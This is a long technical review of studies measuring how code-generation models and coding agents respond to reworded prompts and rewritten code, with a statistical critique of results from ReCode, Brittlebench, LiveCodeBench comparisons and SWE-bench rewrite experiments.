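Rabbi and colleagues repeated ReCode's 28 rewrites in three more languages, using two sizes each of InCoder and CodeGen. Dead code again caused by far the largest drops, with an RD between 78% and 89% for every model in every language. For CodeGen-6B in Java, its RD was 88%, while the other five code rewrites ranged from 32% to 42%.

In the published JavaScript example, the inserted block is a loop that begins `while (false)`. Java's compiler rejects such a loop because its body can never run, so if the Java variants use the same form, no model could have solved them. The share of CodeGen-6B's Java programs that failed to compile rose from 4% to 28% across the code rewrites. But it also rose from 11% to 28% in C++, where such a loop is legal, so invalid prompts can't be the only cause.

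In this study, partial code looks less fragile than docstrings. Averaged over the four models and three languages, RD was 59% for docstrings, 54% for function names, 48% for partial code and 36% for formatting. In ReCode, partial code had the largest drop. The order changed largely because this study appears to average the rewrites in each family, so five mild code rewrites dilute the effect of dead code. Which family ranks as most harmful therefore depends on how a study combines the rewrites within each family.

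Rabbi and colleagues conclude that Java is the most robust of the three languages and C++ the most fragile, but their figures support this only for prompts with partial code. With rewritten code, the average RD was 39% in Java and 61% in C++. With rewritten docstrings, it was 68% in Java and 48% in C++. It was also higher in Java than in C++ with rewritten function names.

These percentages are based on few tasks. Without partial code, the four models solved between 2% and 16% of the original prompts, or 4 to 27 tasks. Rabbi and colleagues ran Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. That probability was below 5% for only six of the 12 drops for docstrings and three of the 12 for function names. For partial code and formatting, where the models started from higher pass rates, it was below 5% for 11 of 12.

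Random variation may have inflated the results further. The paper describes greedy decoding, but its experimental settings list a temperature of 0.2. If the models did sample, five identical prompts could produce five different programs, each with another chance to fail. The results for tense changes suggest that the models did sample. Changing to the past tense had an average RD of 54%, nearly as high as the 61% for typos, whereas the drops in ReCode were 3% for the past tense and 36% for typos. Running the original prompt five times under the same rule would have shown how much of the fall occurs without any rewrite.

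Replacing the seven or so unit tests per task with about 700 raised the average RD only slightly, from 59% to 63% for docstrings and from 48% to 51% for partial code. Weak tests that let wrong programs through on the original prompts therefore do not explain the falls in pass rates.

A few large drops occur in only one model. Rewriting the JavaScript docstring as a series of comments cut InCoder-6B's pass rate from 43% to 2%. The smaller InCoder-1B did slightly better after the change, and CodeGen-6B lost only 6%. Averaging over the models would make this look like a moderate weakness, which none of them has.

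### Worst-case and average falls for the same programs

ReCode's 60.7% for docstrings is a worst-case score and the 2.8% from *NLPerturbator* is an average, so the gap between them is not a measure of how much more robust models became in two years.

Rabbi and colleagues report both RD and the share of all generated programs that passed, so the two kinds of fall can be calculated and compared for the same models, prompts and programs. The table compares them for CodeGen with rewritten docstrings. A negative number means the pass rate rose.

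| Model and language | Fall in the average pass rate | RD, all five variants must pass | RD, three of five must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B, Java | 3% | 45% | 9% |
| CodeGen-2B, C++ | −5% | 43% | 5% |
| CodeGen-2B, JavaScript | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| CodeGen-6B, Java | 18% | 68% | 22% |
| CodeGen-6B, C++ | 1% | 44% | 7% |
| CodeGen-6B, JavaScript | 22% | 65% | 28% |

In C++, CodeGen-2B's average pass rate was slightly higher with the rewritten docstrings than with the originals. Scoring the same programs under the strictest rule gives a fall of 43%. In Java, the model's RD is almost the same, but its average pass rate fell.

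The small drops in pass rate in *NLPerturbator* are much steadier than the large ones in the Java and C++ tests, because Chen and colleagues used stronger models and averaged results over 15 programs per prompt.

### Emotional wording and newer open models

In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma and colleagues tested 14 models on 14,760 HumanEval prompts reworded to express different moods and personalities. One of the newer models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 82% of the original tasks. Their stability score can be roughly converted into percentage points using its formula.

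A perfectly stable model scores two-thirds under the formula, so multiplying a published score by 1.5 gives the average stability. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 0.403 becomes 0.60, which means its score on a task changed by about 40 percentage points on average when the wording changed. The change was about 19 points for CodeLlama-34B and about 3 points for the most stable model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

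The 40-point score counts both the tasks the model newly failed after the rewording and the ones it newly solved. A model that solves 82% of the original tasks can gain at most 18 points, so at least 22 of the 40 must be losses. Its pass rate on the reworded prompts could be anywhere from 42% to 78%. The study also sampled programs at a temperature of 0.2, so random differences between runs add to the score, because gains and losses don't cancel. The result is good evidence that a strong small model gave inconsistent answers, but it doesn't reliably show how many more tasks a user would see fail.

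Across the 14 models, those with higher pass rates tended to be less stable. The correlation was −0.43, but one that strong would arise by chance 12% of the time, so Ma and colleagues rightly don't claim a general trade-off between pass rate and stability.

### Results from 2026

The largest fall on single-function tasks comes from Brittlebench, whose current version dates from October 2026. Damaging words in the prompts cut Qwen-32B's HumanEval pass rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, a relative fall of 98% (see the section on checking meaning). In 2022, ReCode's typos cut CodeGen-16B's pass rate by 38%. The newer model isn't necessarily more fragile, because Brittlebench damages prompts much more heavily than ReCode does. Qwen's starting pass rate is also suspiciously low. WizardCoder, a 2023 model, had solved 43.9% of the same tasks, so something in the test setup probably lowered Qwen's score even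 before any words were damaged.

Models lose more accuracy when prompts are altered more heavily. As Romanou and colleagues added more typos, the accuracy of Qwen-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, averaged over all the study's benchmarks, fell almost steadily. Combining two kinds of rewrite usually lowered accuracy more than applying one. For the small model Qwen3-8B, some pairs lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to about 45%.

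The newest commercial models in the study are GPT-5 (August 2025 version) and Claude Opus 4.5. Their published averages come from multiple-choice questions, where GPT-5 lost 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5% under the most damaging word-level rewrite. The open models lost between 7% and 9.4%, so damaged words still affected frontier models of that generation, and to a similar degree. It is uncertain whether they would lose as much when writing a function, because a program can be correct even if the model misreads an unimportant word, but copying one misspelled variable name can make it crash.

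*NLPerturbator*, *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* and Brittlebench change only the wording or layout of requests and never insert dead code, so they don't retest the most dramatic result of 2022. A model that follows instructions and rewrites the whole function could leave out the dead loop, which CodeGen could not do. None of the studies discussed here ran single-function tests on a model released in the second half of 2026. The newest model with a HumanEval result is Qwen-32B, from the Qwen 3 family of 2025.

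Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps Claude Opus 4.5 cope with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces in the multiple-choice questions. Reasoning made the answers more accurate overall, but the average fall in accuracy under these rewrites shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points. GPT-5, which graded the reasoning, rated it worse when the prompts were damaged.

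## What does a fall in the pass rate measure?

A pass rate can fall because the model misunderstood the rewritten task, which is the usual interpretation. It can also fall because of random variation, because the model had memorized the original wording, or because the prompt was so short that changing a few words left too little to work from. Faulty variants, discussed above, are a further cause. Clearer writing helps against misunderstanding, a second attempt helps against random variation, and only new tasks help if models have memorized the old ones.

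### Misunderstanding the task

If a model misreads a description, its program should still run but solve the wrong problem. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* gives some evidence of this from ten models tested on HumanEval. When the descriptions used vaguer words, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points, while the share of programs that ran without errors fell by only 1.9 points. Most of the new failures were therefore programs that ran but returned wrong answers.

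The collapse on HumanEval in Brittlebench has a different cause. Romanou and colleagues also tested two of their models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, damaging the text in the same ways. "Padding" means adding five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.

| Model and test | Original | Damaged words | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, HumanEval | 47.6% | 1.8% | 36.8% |
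| Llama 3.3-70B, GSM8K | 53.8% | 50.5% | 49.2% |
| Qwen-32B, HumanEval | 37.2% | 0.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen-32B, GSM8K | 65.1% | 50.2% | 20.5% |

Damaging words in the prompts lowered Llama's HumanEval score by 96% but its GSM8K score by only 6%, so it can evidently read damaged English. On HumanEval, the models copied the damaged words into their code, so even programs with the right approach couldn't run.

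Putting a few quotation marks around a word problem leaves every word intact, so misunderstanding doesn't explain Qwen's fall from 65.1% to 20.5% either. Romanou and colleagues attribute the fall to unstable reasoning. The quotation marks might also have changed the format of the answers, so that the scoring software couldn't find them.

### Random variation

Suppose a model has a 0.98 probability of solving each variant of a task, whatever the wording. It will solve all 38 of ReCode's docstring variants only 46% of the time, because 0.98³⁸ is about 0.46. If its probability of solving the original prompt is also 0.98, its Robust Drop (RD) is 53%, close to the 58% that Wang and colleagues reported for CodeGen-16B.

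| Chance of solving each variant | Solves all 5 | Solves all 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 68% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but CodeGen-16B's failures were concentrated on certain tasks. Chance still affects the results under greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues used, because even a harmless rewrite can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

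A worst-case score can fall even if the prompt never changes, as in the *WebCompass* test mentioned earlier. Counting only the worst of four attempts cut Gemini 3 Pro's score by 20%, from 67.0 to 53.6 points out of 100, and Qwen3-VL-235B's by 30%, from 40.0 to 27.8. In a robustness test, Qwen3-VL-235B's larger fall would have looked like greater sensitivity to wording. The scores come from AI judges rather than unit tests, and inconsistent judging may account for part of the fall, so the percentages don't carry over directly to pass rates.

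Average pass rates don't have this bias. If the wording makes no difference, a model should solve about as many variants as original prompts. For rewrites with one variant per task, it should therefore gain about as many tasks as it loses, so comparing gains with losses is a simple test for a real effect. After the change to the past tense, CodeGen-16B lost six HumanEval tasks and gained six, as expected by chance. After translation into German and back, it lost 14 and gained four. If gains and losses were equally likely, 14 or more of the 18 changes would be losses only about 1.5% of the time, so the translation probably lowered performance.

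Near-ties alone are also unlikely to explain why CodeGen-16B had an RD of 42% with random capitals but only 12% with changes to plurals and verb forms, since both rewrites have five variants per task.

The most direct control is to sample the original prompt as many times as there are variants and score the samples under the same worst-case rule. The Java and C++ tests and ReCode lack this control, but some studies of coding agents do repeat their runs on unchanged code.

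### Splitting the variance into difficulty and wording

Romanou and colleagues approach the problem by asking how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the tasks and how much from the wording. They present each task in many versions and record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of these results has two parts:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance within tasks

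The first term is large if a model always solves some tasks and never solves others, so it reflects task difficulty. The second term is large if the model solves some versions of a task and fails others. The second term's share of the total is the *brittleness score*.

If p is the share of all answers that are correct, the total variance is p(1 − p). If pᵢ is the share of correct answers for task i, the variance within that task is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Suppose a model always solves two tasks, solves half the versions of a third and never solves a fourth. Then p is 0.625 and the total variance is 0.234. The variance within the third task is 0.25 and within the others is zero, so the average variance within tasks is 0.0625. The brittleness score is 0.0625 divided by 0.234, or 27%.

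In Brittlebench, the score is around one half for most open models and above a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These scores come from the six multiple-choice benchmarks, so they don't measure how the variance divides on HumanEval.

The part attributed to wording is an upper bound because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. With several runs per prompt, they could have split the variance three ways:

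total variance = task difficulty + effect of wording + variation between runs of the same prompt

With a single run, the last two terms can't be separated. If a model had a 0.5 chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording, and each question had many versions, nearly all the variance would be within questions. The brittleness score would then approach 100% even though wording had no effect. Romanou and colleagues assume that runs differ little under nearly deterministic decoding. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, but they acknowledge that some variation may remain, particularly for models they could reach only through a company's servers.

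The score is also easy to misread for strong models. If a model always solves 99 tasks and solves half the versions of one more, its brittleness score is 50%, although wording affects only 1% of the tasks. The total variance is so small that the one unstable task accounts for half of it. This may be why MMLU, which is fairly easy for recent models, is among the benchmarks where wording accounts for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about saturation and add that harsher rewrites automatically raise the score. The score also counts gains and losses alike, so a high value doesn't mean that rewriting lowers the pass rate.

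### Memorized benchmark text

HumanEval has been public since 2021, and *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* cites an earlier estimate that 8% to 18% of the benchmark overlaps with training datasets. A model that recognizes a prompt can reproduce a solution it has seen. If a rewrite prevents that recognition, the pass rate falls because memorization had inflated the original score. Such a fall is weak evidence of how the model handles the wording of new tasks.

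Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, use this idea to estimate memorization. They assume that performance on memorized text drops abruptly after a small change, while performance based on general understanding declines gradually. For code generation, they use a language model to paraphrase each description five times and sort the paraphrases by their distance from the original. For tasks that start from code, they randomly rename more and more of the variables. The tested model answers each version three times, and they score its answers based on how many edits would turn them into a reference solution.

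Sensitivity is the largest fall in performance between one version and the next. If performance across the six versions is 0.9, 0.85, 0.4, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.45, the fall from the second version to the third.

Djiré and colleagues applied the method to eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. On code generation, most sensitivities were below 0.4. The clearest exception was StarCoder, which scored about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. This fits the hypothesis well, because they list APPS among the datasets in StarCoder's training data. But they also list CodeContest, another of their benchmarks, and StarCoder scored far lower on it, as it did on every benchmark other than APPS. The method therefore seems to have detected only one of the two benchmarks known to be in StarCoder's training data.

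Low sensitivity is hard to interpret too. Researchers have long suspected that Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, and CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws, leaked into training data. Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and below 0.1 on CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign of real generalization, but also suggest that a model may have been trained on the same text so often that small changes to the text have little effect.

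High sensitivity can mean that the model memorized the benchmark or that it lacks the knowledge to solve slightly different versions. Random variation also raises the score, because the largest of five differences between noisy averages will usually be positive even if the paraphrases have no effect. Because the score measures distance from a reference, it can also penalize a correct program written differently. The method can identify benchmarks and models worth examining more closely, but it can't show how much of a fall in the pass rate is due to memorization.

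A fall in the pass rate can be hard to interpret. On MBPP, for example, Djiré and colleagues report generally higher sensitivity than on other code generation tasks. Models may have memorized the benchmark, but a paraphrase can also easily damage its one-sentence descriptions.

### HumanEval against LiveCodeBench

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (April 2026) examines whether short prompts exaggerate the effect of rewriting. It compares HumanEval, whose descriptions average 231 characters, with LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming competition problems. A LiveCodeBench problem has a full description, constraints such as the allowed range of each number, several sample inputs and outputs with explanations, and the input format. Much of this information overlaps.

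The researchers used GPT-5 mini to make three kinds of change to 164 HumanEval and 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks. This produced 3,651 variants, slightly fewer than three per task, because a few tasks were too short or had no constraint to delete.

- **Formatting noise** adds typos, drops colons and brackets, and disturbs the layout.
- **Vaguer wording** replaces precise words with broader ones, such as "sort" with "arrange", and gives functions and inputs less informative names.
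- **A removed requirement** deletes one explicit condition and leaves the rest alone.

The first two are meant to preserve the task. Removing a requirement changes the task, so a model can answer the new request correctly and still fail the old unit tests. In the HumanEval task `intersperse`, for example, the variant keeps the instruction to insert a number into a list but omits that it belongs between every two neighbouring elements. A fall in the pass rate on such prompts measures the effect of the missing requirement and isn't evidence of fragility.

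A second language model judged that at least 99% of the variants with changed formatting or vaguer wording followed the rules. For variants with requirements removed, it judged that 89% did on HumanEval and 85% on LiveCodeBench. Three researchers reviewed 100 variants and agreed with 97% of the model's judgments. Even so, one published example of vaguer wording changes "distinct positive integers" to "different positive numbers", which no longer excludes fractions.

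The ten models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and eight open models with about 7 to 34 billion parameters. Each wrote one program per prompt with greedy decoding. The table shows the average changes, calculated from the published pass rates.

| | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on original prompts | 73.1% | 24.4% |
| Formatting noise | −1.1 points | −0.4 points |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
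| Removed requirement | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |

Part of the contrast arises because pass rates on LiveCodeBench start low and have less room to fall. Relative to the original pass rate, the drop from formatting noise was slightly larger on LiveCodeBench (1.7%) than on HumanEval (1.4%). The contrast remains for the other two changes. Vaguer wording, for example, lowered the pass rate by 9.7% of its original value on HumanEval and 0.8% on LiveCodeBench.

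The near-zero averages hide many changes on individual tasks. The next table adds up the losses and gains of all ten models. The ratio is gains divided by losses, calculated for each model and then averaged, as in the paper.

| Change and benchmark | Losses | Gains | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording, HumanEval | 195 | 79 | 0.40 |
| Vaguer wording, LiveCodeBench | 430 | 411 | 0.99 |
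| Removed requirement, HumanEval | 240 | 47 | 0.20 |
| Removed requirement, LiveCodeBench | 387 | 294 | 0.89 |

The average ratio of gains to losses, 0.89, is somewhat inflated because StarCoder2, which solved few problems, had a ratio of 2.00. Dividing the total of 294 gains by the total of 387 losses gives 0.76. GPT-5 mini, the strongest model on the original LiveCodeBench prompts, lost 105 problems and gained 65 when a requirement was missing, so requirements still matter in long prompts.

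When prompts were worded more vaguely, models failed 16% of the tasks they had originally solved on HumanEval and 17% on LiveCodeBench. Making a working prompt vaguer was therefore about equally risky on both benchmarks. But on LiveCodeBench, unlike HumanEval, a similar number of failures turned into passes. A worst-case score with many variants would count most of the new failures but few of the new passes, so it could make models look fragile on LiveCodeBench too.

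### Do vaguer prompts help, or is it luck?

The researchers attribute the ratio of 0.99 to two effects that cancel out, with some changes removing useful information and others removing misleading cues. But random variation would also produce a ratio close to 1. On HumanEval, losses outnumber gains too heavily for chance to explain the difference.

To support their interpretation, the researchers count the LiveCodeBench problems that improved in at least two models: 69 with vaguer wording and 27 with a removed requirement. They argue that this agreement suggests something in the original prompts was misleading. However, chance would produce similar numbers. If each model's gains fell on random problems, about 58 problems would meet this threshold with vaguer wording and about 31 with a removed requirement. The true expected numbers are probably higher, because gains are likely only on problems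 near the limit of a model's ability. The 15 problems that improved in three or more models with vaguer wording are slightly better evidence, since chance alone would give about six.

In the paper's main example, the task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. A traveller who returned to the start would use each road twice. Since the trip can end anywhere, the traveller uses the roads between the first and last city only once, so it is best to make that path as long as possible. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path. In the sample, the roads add up to 9 and the longest path is 7, which gives 2 × 9 − 7 = 11.

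Given the original prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road, 4, and got 14. Given a variant that omitted the line limiting each road's length to between 1 and 10⁹, it searched for the longest path and solved the task. The researchers think the large bound and a note in the sample to "beware overflow" led the model to the wrong formula.

The paper classifies this as a removed requirement, but the correct program is the same with or without the line because Python integers don't overflow. The case is closer to a meaning-preserving rewrite. Another LiveCodeBench variant deletes the words "distinct positive" from a task that asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of integers. With negative numbers allowed, there is no smallest sum, and only the samples still indicate what the task means. Results for removed requirements therefore mix harmless deletions with serious ones, and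 the mixture may differ between the two benchmarks.

The researchers also examined individual gains to assign causes. Claude Sonnet 4 had 54 gains when a requirement was removed. The researchers attributed 21 of these to removing constraints that had led the model to read the input incorrectly, and 19 to removing constraints that had suggested the wrong algorithm. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had 52 gains when the wording was made vaguer, and the most common causes they assigned were renamed variables and more general terms, with 14 cases each. In one problem, "currency" became "resource", and the model stopped processing the exchanges in reverse order.

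These explanations are plausible, but the researchers looked for them already knowing that each change had helped. A fairer test would show reviewers a mix of changes that helped and changes that hurt, without saying which were which. Sampling each prompt many times would show whether the chance of success had risen. The paper calls its findings exploratory and acknowledges that small differences in results may reflect random variation.

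### Do earlier studies overstate fragility?

The researchers conclude that earlier studies overestimate how fragile code models are when prompts combine descriptions, constraints and examples. They also measured attention, which indicates how strongly a model weighs each part of its input as it writes. On HumanEval, the description received 60% to 86% of the attention. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% went to the input format and samples, and these parts could make up for a damaged description.

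This fits the idea that repeated information protects against damage, but LiveCodeBench problems are harder and newer than HumanEval tasks, as well as longer, and have a different format. Adding constraints and samples to HumanEval tasks, or removing them from LiveCodeBench problems, would isolate the effect of a longer prompt.

Memorization could also explain some of the difference. In an additional HumanEval test, the researchers reworded the descriptions but kept the original function names. Averaged over the ten models, rewording alone lowered the pass rate by 3.9 points, and changing the names as well lowered it by another 3.2. The two effects varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with the reworded descriptions and then lost 7.3 points when the names changed, while StarCoder2 lost 11 points from the rewording and almost nothing from the names. The researchers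 take a strong dependence on names as a sign of memorization. However, a name such as `intersperse` also describes what the function should do, and does so more precisely than its replacement, `place_between`.

Another reply to the claim that earlier studies exaggerate is that many real requests are short. *WebCompass* collected requests for web pages and found that those from everyday use were often underspecified, and that different models built very different pages from them. It used a language model to expand these requests into detailed design documents, because vague requests were too hard to score automatically. Competition problems are also unusually complete, because strangers have to solve them without asking questions.

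Results from HumanEval are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when someone types a sentence or two, but not when they provide a detailed specification. Neither benchmark covers short requests made inside an existing project, where the surrounding code may supply what the request leaves out.

### Searching for rewrites that help

If a change in wording can turn a pass into a failure, it should sometimes be possible to reword a failing prompt so that the model passes. In *From Failing to Passing*, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) search for general rules for doing this. One rule is to restate constraints written in mathematical symbols in plain English, keeping the same limits. The rules may clarify or reorder information but not add any.

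The search starts with six handwritten rules. A language model edits the set after seeing which tasks the rules helped and which they harmed, and the search keeps an edited set if it leads to more solved tasks than the previous one. After ten rounds, Akli and colleagues tested the best set on 300 new problems from each of two benchmarks, using only the problems that a model had failed with the original prompt.

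| Model | LiveCodeBench failures fixed | APPS failures fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23 of 194 (12%) | 22 of 268 (8%) |
| Codestral-22B | 41 of 190 (22%) | 35 of 253 (14%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with Codestral's rules | 26 of 72 (36%) | 30 of 108 (28%) |

The rules also worked better than showing the model its failed program and the error message, a common alternative that fixed 20 of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on LiveCodeBench and 22 on APPS.

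Some of these fixes would probably have followed any change to the prompt. In the April study, making the wording vaguer, which was not meant to help, fixed about 6% of the LiveCodeBench failures for both Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Codestral-22B. The evolved rules fixed two to four times that share, which suggests that they have a real effect. The comparison is rough, because Codestral solved 37% of the original LiveCodeBench prompts in the newer study and 23% in the older one. That gap is larger than the average effect of any of the April study's changes, and it may come from differences in the general instructions or the scoring.

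Because Akli and colleagues applied the final rules only to failed problems, the table includes every problem the rules fixed but none they might have broken. All four searches produced a rule that replaces function names with neutral ones, although less informative names lowered the average pass rate on HumanEval. Applying the rules to every prompt could therefore make the model fail some problems it had already solved. Using them only after a failure avoids this, but requires a test that detects the failure.

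## Do rewrites of a whole codebase affect coding agents?

An agent that fixes a bug in a software project may take dozens of steps to find the relevant code and submit a patch. To test the agent's robustness, researchers usually rewrite the project's code and leave the bug report and tests unchanged.

The study with the most careful statistics, by Mahmud and colleagues (August 2026), used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection of longer tasks. It tested Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code). The mini-SWE agent scaffold gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds separate tools for searching and editing and can pass parts of the work to helper agents. Four models, two scaffolds and two benchmarks make 16 configurations.

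### How the variants are made

Mahmud and colleagues use 14 rewrites. Some are ordinary refactoring, such as swapping the branches of an `if` statement or renaming a local variable. Others add clutter, such as double negations, conditions that are always true and code that never runs. Two add misleading code based on the bug report. The model under test first lists the method names and text strings in the report. One rewrite then inserts an unused variable that contains one of the strings, and the other inserts a method that has one of the names but does nothing. An agent that searches the project for a term from the report will find this dead code too.

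For each variant, the program picks three of the 14 rewrites at random. For each rewrite, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability, so one variant may differ from the original in a few files and another in almost all of them. It always includes the files that the reference fix changes. Within each included file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the rewrite is possible. The rewrites targeted about 7% of a project's source lines in the median case, not counting the lines they added.

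Each agent ran 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 different variants, for a total of 17,280 runs. The models sampled at temperature 1.0, so a single failure on a variant would prove little. Mahmud and colleagues show why a fresh variant for every run is the best use of a fixed number of runs. If R is the number of runs and K the number of runs per variant, the variance of the estimated success rate is

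(K × σ² + ν) / R

Here σ² measures how much the chance of success differs between variants, and ν measures the agent's randomness on a given variant. The variance is lowest when K is 1, but nobody can tell from one run whether a variant is consistently hard.

### Why equivalence is harder to guarantee in a repository

A rewrite that is safe in a short function can change the behavior of a large project, because the effect may depend on code in another file. For example, one of the 14 rewrites replaces a `for` loop with code like this:

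```python
it = iter(items)
while True:
    try:
        item = next(it)
    except StopIteration:
        break
    process(item)
```

This works as long as `iter` and `next` are Python's built-in functions. If the file defines its own function called `next`, the loop calls that one instead. Operators cause similar trouble because `a + b` equals `b + a` for numbers but not for strings, and a project can define `+` to mean anything for its own types.

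Adding unused code can change what a Python program does, because the program can inspect itself. For example, `locals()` returns all the local variables at that point, including an unused one that a rewrite has added. Some frameworks also read the list of methods in a class, so an extra method with an empty body can change the program's behavior.

Such cases are rare, but one variant can rewrite thousands of places. If a rule is unsafe in one place out of 10,000 and a variant applies it in 3,000 places, the chance of at least one fault is about 26%. The program therefore skips any place where it can't confirm the rewrite is safe. It swaps the two sides of `+` only if it can infer suitable types for both, and it doesn't add variables to functions that call `locals()`.

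To check these rules, Mahmud and colleagues applied each rewrite separately, at every possible place, in three Python projects: SymPy (12,994 tests), sqlfluff (10,060) and xarray (19,917). All of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same result as before under all 14 rewrites. The researchers also ran each task's own tests on every variant and discarded any variant whose results differed. These checks are much stronger evidence that the rewrites preserve behavior than the ratings and similarity scores behind ReCode's code rewrites, though tests can't detect changed behavior in code they never run.

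### How far did success rates fall?

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. The largest fall was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Scaffold and benchmark | Success on original code | Fall on variants |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent, Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| OpenCode, Verified | 81.2% | 1.7 points |
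| mini-SWE agent, Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| OpenCode, Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

The average fall is about two points overall. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero in six configurations, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result in 16. Mahmud and colleagues note that these intervals are approximate and may be somewhat too narrow. A stricter method, valid for any number of runs, has a margin of seven to eight points and would not confirm a fall in any single configuration.

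The results for individual tasks are stronger evidence of a real effect. Across 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold, success fell in 142, rose in 80 and stayed the same in the rest. If the rewrites had no effect, falls and rises would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The rewrites therefore do some harm on average, though it is hard to say where.

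Three tasks account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point fall, and the other 23 fell by about 2.5 points on average. With 20 runs per task on both the original and the rewritten code, a difference on a single task must be around 25 points to stand out from noise, and the largest of many noisy differences will usually overstate the real effect. One of the three tasks comes from Element's web client, which is mostly TypeScript, while the rewrites apply only to Python. Mahmud and colleagues accepted any SWE-bench Pro project with at least one suitable Python file. The rewrites probably left the relevant code in this task untouched, so random variation is a likely explanation for its fall. Tasks like this may also hide a real effect of the rewrites, because they test the agent on code that has hardly changed.

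Token use rose more consistently than success rates fell. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, it rose in all eight configurations, by as much as 23.0%, while the number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%. Token use rose partly because the rewrites make files longer, so the agent has more to read at each step. On SWE-bench Pro, token use rose clearly with OpenCode but hardly at all with mini-SWE agent.

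On SWE-bench Verified, Opus with mini-SWE agent took fewer steps on the variants than on the original for every task, 20% fewer on average, and wrote about twice as much per step. On SWE-bench Pro, it took only 1% fewer steps. The rewrites might have caused this odd result, but so might some unnoticed difference between the two sets of runs.

### Is any model more robust than the others?

No single robustness ranking of the four models holds across both scaffolds and both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of any model with mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) but the most with OpenCode (5.2 points). On SWE-bench Pro, Opus with mini-SWE agent had the largest drop in the study, but with OpenCode it had the smallest drop of the four models. Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged robustness frontier" and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold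 and codebase. But the models' ranking by ordinary success rate barely changed.

A simpler reading is that the four models are about equally robust and their order is due to chance. The average falls are small, and with 28 tasks and 20 runs on each side, the 95% margin for one configuration can be as large as four points. The published intervals each describe one configuration and don't test whether two models differ. The data therefore don't show that each model has its own weak spots. Either way, one such test isn't enough reason for a buyer to choose a model for its robustness.

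The claim that the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent, is more robust is also uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, the claim holds only if Qwen is included. Without Qwen, the average fall is 1.6 points with mini-SWE agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. The evidence is better on SWE-bench Pro, where the three models other than Opus lost an average of only 0.3 points with mini-SWE agent.

### What the agents did with the rewritten code

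Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs to see how the rewrites affected the agents. Some agents noticed that something was wrong. In a task from the web browser Qutebrowser, MiniMax checked the project's history, found that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before fixing the bug. In early trials this happened often enough that the researchers limited the decoys to five terms per rewrite and ten files per term. An agent that restores the old code is no longer working on the rewritten code, so its success on that variant makes the measured fall smaller. Restoring the code is also sensible, and a programmer who found such a commit might do the same.

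Other agents tried to clean up the code. Opus simplified the always-true conditions in Qutebrowser as part of its patch, which took effort and made the patch larger and riskier. In Openlibrary, a library catalogue, Opus searched for a term from the bug report, and the unused variables added as decoys misled it. In Pytest, a testing tool, a rewrite had split a log message in two. When a test failed on that code, Kimi attributed the failure to the split message instead of its own edit and submitted a wrong patch.

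The researchers chose most of these runs because the runs had failed or looked unusual, so this sample shows how rewrites can cause trouble but not how often. The main results don't separate the effects of the 14 rewrites either, because each variant combines three. It remains unknown whether dead code harms agents as much as it harmed the completion models of 2022. Mahmud and colleagues describe versions of the test that would apply one rewrite at a time or leave the files that need fixing unchanged, but they haven't run them.

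Two features of the design limit the conclusions. First, the researchers picked tasks that Opus had already solved, so that they could measure a drop in success. This selection can't create a false drop, because they reran the original tasks 20 times, but it leaves out harder problems, where agents may depend more on how the code is written. Second, the score is an average over random variants. It can't be turned into a worst-case score like ReCode's, because each variant was run only once, which isn't enough to tell a failure caused by the variant from a chance failure.

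### Hiding the code that the agent needs

Rewrites designed to make the relevant code hard to find harm agents' performance far more. Li, Zhang and colleagues published such a test, *RepoMirage*, in May 2026, three months before the study that Mahmud and colleagues describe as, to their knowledge, the first of its kind. *RepoMirage* starts from the observation that agents often solve SWE-bench Verified tasks after reading very little. GPT-5 looked inside only one file in 54% of its successful runs.

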